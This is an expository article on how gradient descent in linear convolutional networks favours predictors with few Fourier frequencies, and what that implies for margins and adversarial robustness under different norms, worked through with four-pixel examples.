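# Frequency sparsity in convolutional networks and its effect on adversarial robustness

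## Norms, margins and the Fourier transform of an image

A convolutional network is frequency-sparse when its output depends on only a few of the spatial frequencies in its input image. A spatial frequency is a regular pattern of light and dark stripes, coarse or fine, and every image is a sum of such patterns. Convolutional networks are classifiers that slide a grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. Engineers train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on labelled examples. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that, for convolutional networks without nonlinear steps, gradient descent leads under certain conditions to predictors that use few frequencies, even though the training objective contains no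 term about frequency.

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier's output stays the same when someone makes small changes to the input to fool it. A classifier that relies on few frequencies withstands some kinds of small change better than others. To identify which kinds, we need to measure the size of a change, measure how far the classifier's correct classifications are from being wrong, and split an image into frequencies.

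### What counts as a small change

Treat an image as a list x of D numbers, one per pixel (a colour image has three per pixel). An adversarial perturbation is a second list δ, small in size, such that the classifier gives x + δ a different label from x. "Small" means nothing until someone picks a measure of size, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly makes the norm and the permitted radius part of the definition. Three norms dominate the literature:

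- ‖δ‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes |δ[i]|
- ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes
- ‖δ‖∞, the largest single absolute change

A limit on the ℓ1 norm caps the total amount of change, so an attacker can concentrate it all in a few pixels and alter those drastically. A limit on the ℓ2 norm caps the energy of the change, which is the sum of the squared pixel changes, so one large change counts more than many small ones with the same total. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the ℓ∞ norm as a limit on how much each pixel can change, with no limit on how many pixels change, so an attacker can alter the whole image faintly. They add that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

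*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the reference budgets of AutoAttack, a widely used set of automated attacks. The table shows the scale of these budgets on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1.

| Norm | Budget | Spent on as few numbers as possible | Spread evenly over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
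| ℓ1 | 12 | 12 numbers change across the full range | every number changes by about 1/255 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | one number changes by half the range | every number changes by about 2.3/255 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | one number changes by 8/255 | every number changes by 8/255 |

The smallest step an 8-bit image can record is 1/255. Changing every value in the image by one step uses the whole ℓ1 budget, while the ℓ∞ budget allows each value to change by eight steps.

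An ℓ1 budget permits a few large changes, and ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes this way, but they can mostly succeed without doing so. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) reports tests of three ℓ1 attacks on ordinarily trained networks, with a cap on the change to any single number. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, some cap of 32/255 or lower kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success; the median was 97%. At those caps, the largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the attack spread over nearly three times as many numbers. Results were less uniform for networks trained on adversarial examples.

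A network's measured robustness also depends on the choice of norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) scored ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built for robustness. Measured robustness fell by 12.3 percentage points on average when the score covered several norms instead of ℓ∞ alone, and by 23.5 points when each model was scored on its worst norm. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

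### Linear classifiers and their margins

A linear classifier has one weight per pixel. Collect the weights in a vector β, the linear predictor; the classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products to get the score ⟨β, x⟩, and answers +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. If the true label is y, also +1 or −1, then the answer is right exactly when y⟨β, x⟩ is positive. A dataset is linearly separable when some β gets every example right. (Many classifiers also add a constant to the score. Appending a pixel that always equals 1 has the same effect, though it slightly alters the definition of the best classifier.)

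Doubling β doubles every score without changing any prediction, so the raw score doesn't measure how safely a classifier is right. The margin corrects for this by dividing the smallest value of y⟨β, x⟩ over the training set by a norm of β. The choice of norm matters, as we can see by comparing three predictors on a training set with one example. The example is x = (3, 1, 1, 1), in arbitrary brightness units, with label +1, and all three predictors classify it correctly.

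| Predictor β | Score | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 12 | 2 | **3.46** | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | **6** |

Each bold entry is the largest margin that any predictor can reach on this example after dividing by the given norm. The predictor that reaches it uses only one pixel for the ℓ1 norm, is proportional to the example for the ℓ2 norm, and weighs all pixels equally for the ℓ∞ norm.

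Margins connect to perturbations through the dual norm. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, define the dual of a norm as the largest inner product that a vector can have with any vector of norm at most one. In terms of attacks, the dual norm of β is the most that a perturbation of size one can move the score. Take β = (3, 1, 1, 1) and a perturbation budget ε:

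- Under an ℓ∞ limit, the worst perturbation lowers every pixel by ε. The score falls by (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)ε = 6ε, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of β.
- Under an ℓ1 limit, the worst perturbation puts everything on the pixel with the largest weight. The score falls by 3ε, which is ε times the ℓ∞ norm of β.
- Under an ℓ2 limit, the worst perturbation points directly against β, and the score falls by about 3.46ε, which is ε times the ℓ2 norm of β.

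The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. A predictor with a large margin in one norm is therefore robust to perturbations measured in the dual norm.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the first of these calculations to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the weights have average magnitude m and the image has D pixels, a change of ε at every pixel can move the score by εmD. The effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, without the change becoming any easier to see. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%.

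### Splitting an image into frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of D pixel values as D coefficients, one for each wave pattern that fits a whole number of times across the image. In the unitary version, the coefficient at frequency k is

x̂[k] = (1/√D) Σₚ x[p] e^(−2πipk/D), with p running from 0 to D − 1.

The result is a complex number whose magnitude gives the wave's strength and whose angle, the phase, gives its position. For a photograph, we apply the same formula along the rows and then the columns, but a single row of pixels is enough for the theory.

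With D = 4 the factor in front is ½, and the exponential takes only the values 1, −i, −1 and i. The example x = (3, 1, 1, 1) transforms as follows:

- k = 0, the constant pattern: ½(3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3
- k = 1, one cycle across the row: ½(3 − i − 1 + i) = 1
- k = 2, strict alternation from pixel to pixel: ½(3 − 1 + 1 − 1) = 1
- k = 3, the mirror image of k = 1: ½(3 + i − 1 − i) = 1

The coefficients are (3, 1, 1, 1), the same as the pixel values of x. This makes x a convenient test case, because if training on it produces a predictor with few frequencies and not one with few pixels, the cause must lie in the training or the network. Most vectors differ from their coefficients. The predictor (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, uses one pixel but contains every frequency equally, since its coefficients are (½, ½, ½, ½). The coefficients of (1, 1, 1, 1), which uses every pixel, are (2, 0, 0, 0), so it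 contains a single frequency.

"Unitary" means that the transform preserves inner products and therefore the ℓ2 norm. For example, it maps (1, 0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, ½, ½). Both vectors have ℓ2 norm 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 2. An ℓ2 margin is therefore the same whether computed from pixels or frequencies, while margins in the other two norms generally change.

Convolution becomes simple in this new description. In a circular convolution, a filter w slides along the row of pixels and wraps around from the last pixel to the first:

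(w ⋆ x)[i] = (1/√D) Σₖ w[k] x[(i − k) mod D].

Each output pixel mixes several input pixels, but by the convolution theorem, the Fourier coefficient of w ⋆ x at frequency k is just the product of the two coefficients at that frequency, ŵ[k] · x̂[k]. For example, the filter w = (1, 1, 0, 0) averages each pixel with its neighbour, so it turns (3, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 2, 1, 1). The filter's coefficients are (1, (1−i)/2, 0, (1+i)/2). Multiplying them by the input's coefficients, which are also (3, 1, 1, 1), gives (3, (1−i)/2, 0, (1+i)/2), the transform of (2, 2, 1, 1). The coefficient at k = 2 is zero because averaging neighbours removes a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

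Sources define convolution differently. Deep-learning software usually reads the pixel at i + k where the formula above has i − k, which signal-processing engineers call cross-correlation. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021) use cross-correlation in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, so their version of the theorem has the complex conjugate of ŵ[k] in the product. Faghri and colleagues use the i − k form. Conjugation reverses the sign of the phase but doesn't change the magnitude, so a predictor has the same number of frequencies under either convention.

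### Many perfect solutions, and the one that training finds

A model is overparametrized when it has more adjustable weights than training examples. It can usually fit its data perfectly in infinitely many ways. With the single example x = (3, 1, 1, 1), adding any multiple of a vector whose inner product with x is zero, such as (0, 1, −1, 0), doesn't change a predictor's training score. The predictors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 100, −100, 0) both give x a score of 3, but the second is much less robust. Brightening the third pixel by slightly more than 0.03 flips the second predictor's answer and has no effect on the first.

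The training data don't determine which of these two is learned, so something in the training procedure must. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. In regression, the simplest case, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Classification is harder to analyse because the usual loss functions approach zero only as the scores go to infinity, so the weights grow without bound and do not converge. The direction of β can still converge, and only the direction affects the predicted classes.

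*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) identifies that direction for gradient descent applied directly to β. The theorem assumes linearly separable data, a sufficiently small fixed step size, and a smooth decreasing loss whose slope decays exponentially, such as the logistic loss. From any starting point, β then converges in direction to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin.

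This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with a high score contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so as the scores grow, nearly all of each step comes from the examples with the lowest scores, which set the margin. The weights also grow until the starting point is negligible in comparison. With only one training example, every step adds a multiple of x to β, so the direction of β tends to (3, 1, 1, 1), which has the largest margin under the ℓ2 norm in the table of margins.

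Convergence is very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a nonlinear convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, although the theorem does not apply to that network. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the error on held-out images fell more slowly, from 12.4% to 8.9%.

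The ℓ2 norm in the theorem is specific to gradient descent. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the largest ℓ1 margin instead, and the optimizer Adam had still not reached the ℓ2 solution after two million epochs in a two-dimensional test. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) later extended the connection between an algorithm's norm and its margin to homogeneous networks, a class that includes many nonlinear networks.

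Since the ℓ2 norm is the same in pixels and in frequencies, gradient descent on β does not favor predictors with few frequencies. A linear convolutional network can represent the same predictors, yet Gunasekar and colleagues showed that training its filters leads to a different predictor than training β directly. Which small changes to an image fool that predictor? And how much of the answer holds for the nonlinear networks that people use?

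## How convolution makes gradient descent favour few frequencies

Gunasekar and colleagues compared two kinds of linear network that turn an image into a single score. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every value from the previous layer, each through its own weight. In a linear convolutional network of depth L, the first L − 1 layers are circular convolutions with full-width kernels w₁, …, w_(L−1), and the last layer is dense, with D weights w_L. In either network, multiplying out the layers gives a single linear predictor β.

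Linear convolutional and fully connected networks can represent the same predictors. A kernel with weights (√D, 0, …, 0) copies its input unchanged, so a convolutional network with only such kernels computes ⟨w_L, x⟩, where w_L can be any vector. Identity matrices copy the input in the same way in a fully connected network. The best achievable training loss is therefore the same for both architectures. They differ only in the weights they use to represent each predictor. For four pixels and two layers, the convolutional network has 8 weights and a fully connected network with four hidden units has 20, while the predictor β has four entries in both cases.

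### One chain of weights per frequency

The convolution theorem gives a simple formula for β̂, the Fourier coefficients of the predictor. Start with two layers. Under the cross-correlation convention, which Gunasekar and colleagues use, the first layer turns the coefficient x̂[k] into x̂[k] ŵ₁[k]\*, where the star marks the complex conjugate. The dense layer then takes the inner product with w₂. Because the unitary transform preserves inner products, the score is

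Σₖ x̂[k] ŵ₁[k]\* ŵ₂[k]\*.

The score is also ⟨β, x⟩, which equals Σₖ x̂[k] β̂[k]\*. The two sums agree for every image only if β̂[k] = ŵ₁[k] ŵ₂[k]. Each further convolution adds one more factor, so at depth L

β̂[k] = ŵ₁[k] ŵ₂[k] ⋯ ŵ_L[k].

For example, the averaging kernel w₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0) has coefficients (1, (1−i)/2, 0, (1+i)/2), and the last layer w₂ = (1, 0, 0, 0) has coefficients (½, ½, ½, ½). Their products are (½, (1−i)/4, 0, (1+i)/4), which is the transform of β = (½, ½, 0, 0). Calculating the output directly gives the same β, since this network adds the first two pixels and halves the sum. The kernel's coefficient at k = 2 is zero, so β has no component at that frequency for any choice of w₂.

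One kernel weight can affect every entry of β when the weights are expressed in terms of pixels, but in terms of frequencies, each layer has D weights, one per frequency, and each affects only the entry of β̂ at its own frequency. Gunasekar and colleagues call a network with this structure a linear diagonal network, because each layer's weight matrix is zero off the diagonal.

The equivalence extends to training. Unlike most changes of variables, a unitary transform rotates the axes without stretching them, so it preserves the direction of steepest descent. A gradient step on the kernel weights is therefore also a gradient step on their Fourier coefficients, with the same step size. This makes training a convolutional network on pixels the same as training a diagonal network, with complex weights, on frequencies. The chains influence each other only through the loss, which depends on the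 total score.

### Small weights and large margins

Next, collect all the weights of a network in one long list w. Scaling w by a factor c scales β by c^L, a property called homogeneity. Gunasekar and colleagues proved a theorem for every homogeneous way of building a linear predictor out of weights. It assumes separable data and the exponential loss, under which an example with y⟨β, x⟩ = s contributes e^(−s). It also assumes that training drives the loss to zero while the weights and the gradient with respect to β settle into fixed directions. For almost all datasets and starting points, the weights then approach the direction of a stationary point of this problem:

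minimize ‖w‖₂² subject to yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example n.

(A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be one.)

As with a single layer, the lowest-scoring examples come to dominate the gradient, so the negative gradient with respect to β converges in direction to a sum z = Σ αₙyₙxₙ over those examples, with every αₙ ≥ 0. The chain rule then gives the step for each weight. Once w has a fixed direction, so do the steps. Their sum eventually outweighs the initial weights, so w must point in the same direction as the steps. Lagrange multipliers give the same condition for the minimization problem, namely that w is a combination, with nonnegative factors αₙ, of the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality.

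Because the network is homogeneous, using 1 as the minimum score in the constraints does not affect how inputs are classified. Requiring scores of at least 100 would scale up the solution without changing its direction. In a network without this property, each required score could lead to a different classifier. The preference for small weights also depends on the loss function, and Gunasekar and colleagues warn that it is much more fragile under a squared loss.

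### The weight cost of a predictor

Many settings of the weights give the same β, but their sums of squares can differ greatly. For example, two weights in a chain whose product must be 6 could be 6 and 1, with squares that add up to 37, or √6 and √6, with squares that add up to 12. The induced regularizer R(β) is the smallest sum of squared weights with which an architecture can represent β. Minimizing ‖w‖₂² under the margin constraints is therefore equivalent to minimizing R(β) under the same constraints. This equivalence holds for minima but can fail for other stationary points, so Gunasekar and colleagues proved their results for the two architectures directly.

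Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, call the same quantity the representation cost and trace the idea to work on smoothing and regularization in the 1970s. The representation cost also describes the effect of weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty on squared weights to the training loss. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that this penalty is equivalent to a penalty R(β) on the predictor.

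For the convolutional network, R follows from the product formula and the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. By this inequality, the average of L nonnegative numbers is at least the L-th root of their product, and the two are equal when all the numbers are equal.

1. The unitary transform preserves ℓ2 norms, so ‖w‖₂² is the sum of |ŵₗ[k]|² over all layers l and frequencies k.
2. At a single frequency k, the L numbers |ŵₗ[k]|² have the product |β̂[k]|². Their average is therefore at least |β̂[k]|^(2/L), and their sum is at least L|β̂[k]|^(2/L).
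3. Adding up the frequencies gives ‖w‖₂² ≥ L Σₖ |β̂[k]|^(2/L).
4. Some weights reach this bound. Give every layer the magnitude |β̂[k]|^(1/L) at frequency k, and put the whole phase of β̂[k] into the first layer. Because β is real, β̂[k] and β̂[D − k] are complex conjugates. The chosen coefficients have the same symmetry, so they belong to real kernels.

The induced regularizer of the convolutional network is therefore

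R(β) = L Σₖ |β̂[k]|^(2/L).

For two layers this is 2‖β̂‖₁, twice the Fourier-ℓ1 norm. The last step requires full-width kernels, because the Fourier coefficients of a shorter kernel can't all be chosen freely.

In a fully connected network, the weights do not split into chains. The ℓ2 norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Applying the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means once, to the squared norms of the L layers, then gives ‖w‖₂² ≥ L‖β‖₂^(2/L). Some rank-one matrices reach this bound, so R(β) = L‖β‖₂^(2/L).

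The fully connected formula raises the ℓ2 norm of the whole vector to the power 2/L, so a predictor with a smaller norm has a smaller value at every depth. The convolutional formula instead raises the magnitude of each Fourier coefficient to that power before adding, which gives a larger value when β is spread over many frequencies. For example, a predictor with a single Fourier coefficient of 1 and one with four coefficients of ½ both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so the fully connected formula gives them the same value. The convolutional formula gives the second predictor twice the value of the first in a two-layer network and 2.8 times the value in a four-layer one. As L grows, |β̂[k]|^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero coefficient, so the ratio approaches 4, the number of frequencies the second predictor uses.

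### The predictors that training reaches

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that β converges in direction to a solution of one of these problems under the conditions above, plus a technical condition on the phases of β̂ for convolutional networks. Each problem has the constraints yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ ≥ 1.

| Network | Quantity to minimize | Limit of training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | ‖β‖₂ | the minimum |
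| Convolutional, two layers | ‖β̂‖₁ | the minimum |
| Convolutional, L > 2 layers | ‖β̂‖_(2/L) | a stationary point |

Minimizing a norm while keeping every score at 1 or more is the same as maximizing the margin in that norm. A fully connected network of any depth therefore reaches the largest ℓ2 margin, as does gradient descent on β itself. One convolutional layer is enough to replace the ℓ2 norm with the Fourier-ℓ1 norm.

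An ℓ1 norm favours zeros because raising |β̂[k]| by a small amount adds the same to the norm whether the coefficient starts at zero or at ten. The best predictor therefore puts all its weight on the frequencies that raise the scores most per unit. Under a squared ℓ2 norm, the first small amount at any frequency adds almost nothing, so the best predictor uses a little of every frequency that helps. "Few" is relative to the number of training examples. By a standard result in convex geometry, N examples always admit a minimizer of ‖β̂‖₁ that combines at most N waves, counting k and D − k as one wave. This is a strong restriction when N is much smaller than D, but may be no restriction when N is large.

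With more than two layers, the exponent 2/L is below 1 and ‖β̂‖_(2/L) is no longer a norm. At L = 3, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum has size 2^(3/2) (about 2.8), which violates the triangle inequality. This makes the minimization problem non-convex, and it can have many stationary points, so the theorem for deeper networks does not guarantee the best predictor. Ongie and Parhi found the same kind of non-convexity in networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. When such a network has more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, mixing two functions of low representation cost can give a function with a higher representation cost than either.

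In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) derived the convolutional and diagonal results from a single theorem. They studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and needed fewer assumptions about convergence. Their framework also covers linear transforms other than the Fourier transform. A designer who wants predictors that are sparse under one of these transforms can build a linear network whose layers become diagonal under it.

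### The four-pixel example

The earlier training set has one example, x = (3, 1, 1, 1), with label +1. The Fourier coefficients of x are also (3, 1, 1, 1).

The fully connected network maximizes the ℓ2 margin, so its β is a positive multiple of x, as under direct training. For the score to be exactly 1, β must be x/12 = (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12).

For the two-layer convolutional network, Hölder's inequality bounds the score by the ℓ1 norm of β̂ times the ℓ∞ norm of x̂:

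1 ≤ ⟨β, x⟩ = ⟨β̂, x̂⟩ ≤ ‖β̂‖₁ ‖x̂‖∞ = 3‖β̂‖₁.

So ‖β̂‖₁ is at least 1/3. The choice β̂ = (1/3, 0, 0, 0) gives a score of 1 and a norm of 1/3, so it is optimal. It is the only optimum, because equality in Hölder's inequality requires β̂ to be zero wherever |x̂[k]| is below its maximum of 3, which it reaches only at k = 0. Transforming back gives β = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6).

The result depends on whether the network is diagonal in frequencies or in pixels. A third architecture, the diagonal network on pixels, multiplies each pixel by its own weight in every layer. Its induced regularizer is L Σₚ |β[p]|^(2/L), the same formula as for convolution but with pixels in place of frequencies. The table lists R for two-layer networks of all three kinds. Each predictor in the table gives x a score of 1, and bold marks the lowest R that any predictor with that score can reach.

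| Predictor β | Fourier coefficients β̂ | Fully connected | Convolutional | Diagonal on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | **0.58** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | (1/3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | **0.67** | 1.33 |
| (1/3, 0, 0, 0) | (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.67 | 1.33 | **0.67** |

Since x looks the same in pixels and in frequencies, the architecture alone determines whether the predictor uses one frequency or one pixel.

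The trained networks agree on the training image but can disagree on others. The convolutional network's predictor weights all four pixels equally, while the fully connected network's predictor gives the first pixel three times the weight of any other. If brightness is measured relative to mid-grey, pixel values can be negative, and the image (−2, 1, 1, 1) gets a score of +1/6 from the convolutional network and −1/4 from the fully connected one.

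### How one frequency outgrows the others

The theorems identify where training ends, and their proof for two layers also shows how it gets there. Let z be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to β, and η the step size. One step of gradient descent adds η ẑ[k] ŵ₂[k]\* to ŵ₁[k], and η ẑ[k] ŵ₁[k]\* to ŵ₂[k]. Each layer's coefficient grows in proportion to the other layer's coefficient at the same frequency, so large coefficients grow faster than small ones. When gradient descent acts on β directly, each step adds η ẑ[k] to β̂[k], regardless of the current size of β̂[k].

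In the four-pixel example, suppose both layers start at (0.2, 0, 0, 0). All their Fourier coefficients are then 0.1, and every entry of β̂ is 0.01. With a single training example, z is always a positive multiple of x, so the constant frequency has three times the growth rate of the others. For very small steps, when β̂[0] has grown by a factor of g, the other coefficients have grown only by a factor of the cube root of g. They are at about 0.046 when β̂[0] reaches 1, and at 0.1 when it reaches 10. Training β directly from zero keeps the ratio of β̂[0] to the other coefficients at 3 to 1 throughout.

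Gunasekar and colleagues proved the general version for two layers. If the limiting gradient is stronger at one frequency than at another, the ratio of the two coefficients of β̂ grows without bound. Only frequencies where the gradient has its greatest magnitude can remain in the limit, which is the optimality condition for the minimum Fourier-ℓ1 norm. For two layers and one training example, Yun and colleagues proved convergence, provided that the first layer starts out larger than the second in every component.

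### Which frequencies survive

R does not change when a coefficient of β̂ moves from a coarse pattern to a fine one, so the theorem implies a preference for few frequencies but not for low ones. Reversing the sign of every second pixel in the example gives x = (3, −1, 1, −1), with Fourier coefficients (1, 1, 3, 1). The same use of Hölder's inequality shows that the two-layer convolutional network now learns β̂ = (0, 0, 1/3, 0), or β = (1/6, −1/6, 1/6, −1/6). This predictor responds only to strict alternation between neighbouring pixels, the finest pattern that four pixels can hold.

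Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, tracked how this selection happens during training. They analysed a network with one full-width convolution and one dense layer, trained slowly from small random weights. They used a squared loss, so the margin theorems do not cover their case, but the product structure is the same. The network learns the patterns that best distinguish the average images of the classes, from broad distinctions to fine ones. For each pattern, the kernel's Fourier coefficients at first grow exponentially, at rates set by the strength of each frequency in the pattern. Growth stops once the network's output fits the pattern. The strongest frequencies grow fastest and produce this fit while the weaker ones are still close to their small starting values.

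Pinson and colleagues observed this in networks trained on pure cosines, on four geometric shapes and on photographs from four classes of CIFAR-10. For the shapes and photographs, the kernel became a mixture of a few dominant frequencies, while the first layer of a fully connected linear network learned the whole patterns. Frequencies that had grown while the convolutional network learned a broad distinction were already larger when it began learning the next one, so the kernel tended to reuse them.

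Training on photographs favours coarse, low-frequency patterns. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, note that the power of natural images falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency. They extended the formula for R to two-dimensional images and to networks with several outputs, using explicit weight decay so that the result doesn't depend on a particular loss function. They argued from this result that training makes convolutional networks most sensitive to the frequencies common in the training images, and that this effect grows with depth.

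A frequency can be strong in the training images and still be useless for telling them apart. This happens when the second training example is (1, 3, 1, 1), with label −1. Its Fourier coefficients are (3, −i, −1, i), so in both images the constant frequency is three times as strong as any other. It is also identical in both, so it cannot separate them. The margin constraints require the two scores to differ by at least 2, and the difference between the images has Fourier coefficients (0, 1 + i, 2, 1 − i). Hölder's inequality then gives ‖β̂‖₁ ≥ 1, and the only predictor that meets the constraints with ‖β̂‖₁ = 1 is β̂ = (0, 0, 1, 0). The two-layer convolutional network discards the constant frequency, although it is the strongest in the training images, and keeps only the highest frequency.

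## When training reaches the frequency-sparse solution

Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem on linear convolutional networks describes where training ends, assuming that the loss goes to zero, that the weights and the gradient with respect to β converge in direction, and that the phases of β̂ converge. The last assumption is needed only for frequencies that disappear in the limit, since for the others it follows from the convergence of the weights.

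Nobody can check these conditions before training, and linear networks sometimes fail to train. In the smallest example, the input is one pixel, x = 1, with label +1, and the network has two weights, so its score is w₁w₂. If the weights start at 1 and −1, gradient flow shrinks both towards zero at the same rate. The score rises from −1 towards 0 and never becomes positive.

### Assumptions that later work removed

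Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) studied gradient flow on homogeneous networks in general. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) combines the two papers' results into one theorem for the exponential and logistic losses. If the total training loss ever falls below 1, it converges to zero, and the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing ‖w‖₂² under the margin constraints. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction converges, which Lyu and Li had assumed.

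The combined theorem does not assume that the weights converge, and it assumes less about the loss. However, its stationary point is for the optimization problem over the weights, and it can correspond to a poor predictor. Suppose that both layers of the two-layer, four-pixel network start with a Fourier coefficient of zero at k = 0. Each coefficient grows in proportion to the other, so both stay at zero. The network then has to fit x = (3, 1, 1, 1) using the remaining frequencies, for example with β̂ = (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), whose Fourier-ℓ1 norm is three times the minimum. These weights are at a stationary point but not a local minimum, because slightly raising both coefficients at k = 0 would allow a smaller ‖w‖₂².

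Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow can end at such points in two-layer diagonal networks. Their construction starts from specially chosen weights, and they did not estimate how often a random start would lead there. They also proved that in two-layer linear networks without shared weights, a stationary point is a global minimum if no hidden unit ends with all its weights at zero. That guarantee fails for networks with shared weights, which include convolutional networks. For full-width kernels, proofs that work directly with β̂ avoid the problem.

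Yun and colleagues gave such a proof with fewer assumptions. They write a linear network's output as a data tensor, an array that depends linearly on the image, multiplied by one weight vector per layer. For some architectures, this tensor is a sum of orthogonal terms whose directions are the same for every image, and a change of basis makes the network diagonal. For full-width convolution, the new basis is the Fourier waves.

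In this basis, gradient flow increases |ŵₗ[k]|² at the same rate in every layer, so the differences in this quantity between layers never change. If the last layer starts strictly smaller in magnitude than each of the others at every frequency, the other layers stay above a fixed positive level, so the gradient cannot vanish while any loss remains. Yun and colleagues deduce that the loss at time t is at most a constant divided by t. Setting the last layer to zero and drawing the others at random satisfies their condition with probability one and excludes both of the failures described above.

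Yun and colleagues' theorem needs no separate assumption about phases, but it still assumes that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction. The version published at ICLR 2021 claimed to remove this assumption too, but they later found an error in the argument and withdrew the claim. The assumption is unnecessary for fully connected networks, and for two-layer networks trained on a single example. Their results hold only for gradient flow, whereas Gunasekar and colleagues allow steps of finite size.

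### Initial scale and the training loss

With an exponential or logistic loss, the weights grow without bound, so their starting values become negligible. With a squared loss, the weights converge to a finite solution that depends on where they started.

Yun and colleagues worked out this dependence for regression. For convolutional networks their theorem requires even images, meaning that x[p] = x[D − p], so that all Fourier coefficients are real. The first L − 1 layers start with the same Fourier coefficients αη[k], where α is the initial scale and η the initial shape, and the last layer starts at zero. Gradient flow then converges to a perfect fit that minimizes a function of β̂ with two simple limits:

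| Initial scale | Quantity that training minimizes |
|---|---|
| α → 0 | Σₖ \|β̂[k]\| / \|η[k]\|^(L−2) |
| α → ∞ | Σₖ \|β̂[k]\|² / \|η[k]\|^(2L−2) |

The first row is a weighted Fourier-ℓ1 norm and the second is a weighted, squared ℓ2 norm. Between these limits, the function grows quadratically for small coefficients and linearly for large ones. Therefore, only a small initial scale gives sparse solutions in regression. Depth changes the weights in the sum but leaves the exponent at 1, whereas in classification the exponent is 2/L. For two layers and a vanishing initial scale, the function does not depend on the shape η.

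The image x = (3, 1, 1, 1) is even, so we can follow the whole path. Take two layers with w₁ = (2α, 0, 0, 0) and w₂ = 0, which makes every coefficient of ŵ₁ equal to α. Solving the equations of gradient flow gives

β̂[k] = (α²/2) sinh(2θ x̂[k]),

where θ starts at zero and increases during training. With s = sinh(2θ), the score is 6α²(s + s³), and β̂[0] is 3 + 4s² times as large as each of the other coefficients. The loss function affects only how fast θ increases and whether it stops. Regression with a target of 1 stops when the score reaches 1, while classification continues along the same path indefinitely.

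| Initial scale α | Ratio of β̂[0] to the others after regression | Ratio in classification at a loss of 0.01 | Loss at which the ratio reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10^(−32,400) |
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 10^(−324) |
| 0.1 | 27 | 73 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 563 | 1,557 | 0.93 |

A ratio of 3 corresponds to the ℓ2 solution, which a fully connected network also reaches, and an infinite ratio corresponds to the frequency-sparse solution. In classification, training eventually reaches the sparse solution from any initial scale, but with a large initial scale the network stays near the ℓ2 solution until the loss is extremely small.

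*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) proves a general form of this trade-off for diagonal networks. All weights start at scale α, and gradient flow stops when the exponential loss reaches ε. For large α, the predictor has the largest ℓ2 margin if log(1/ε) is much smaller than α^L. At the boundary, where the two are comparable, the predictor minimizes the same kind of function as in regression, part-way between ℓ1 and ℓ2, provided that the lowest-scoring examples stay the same during training.

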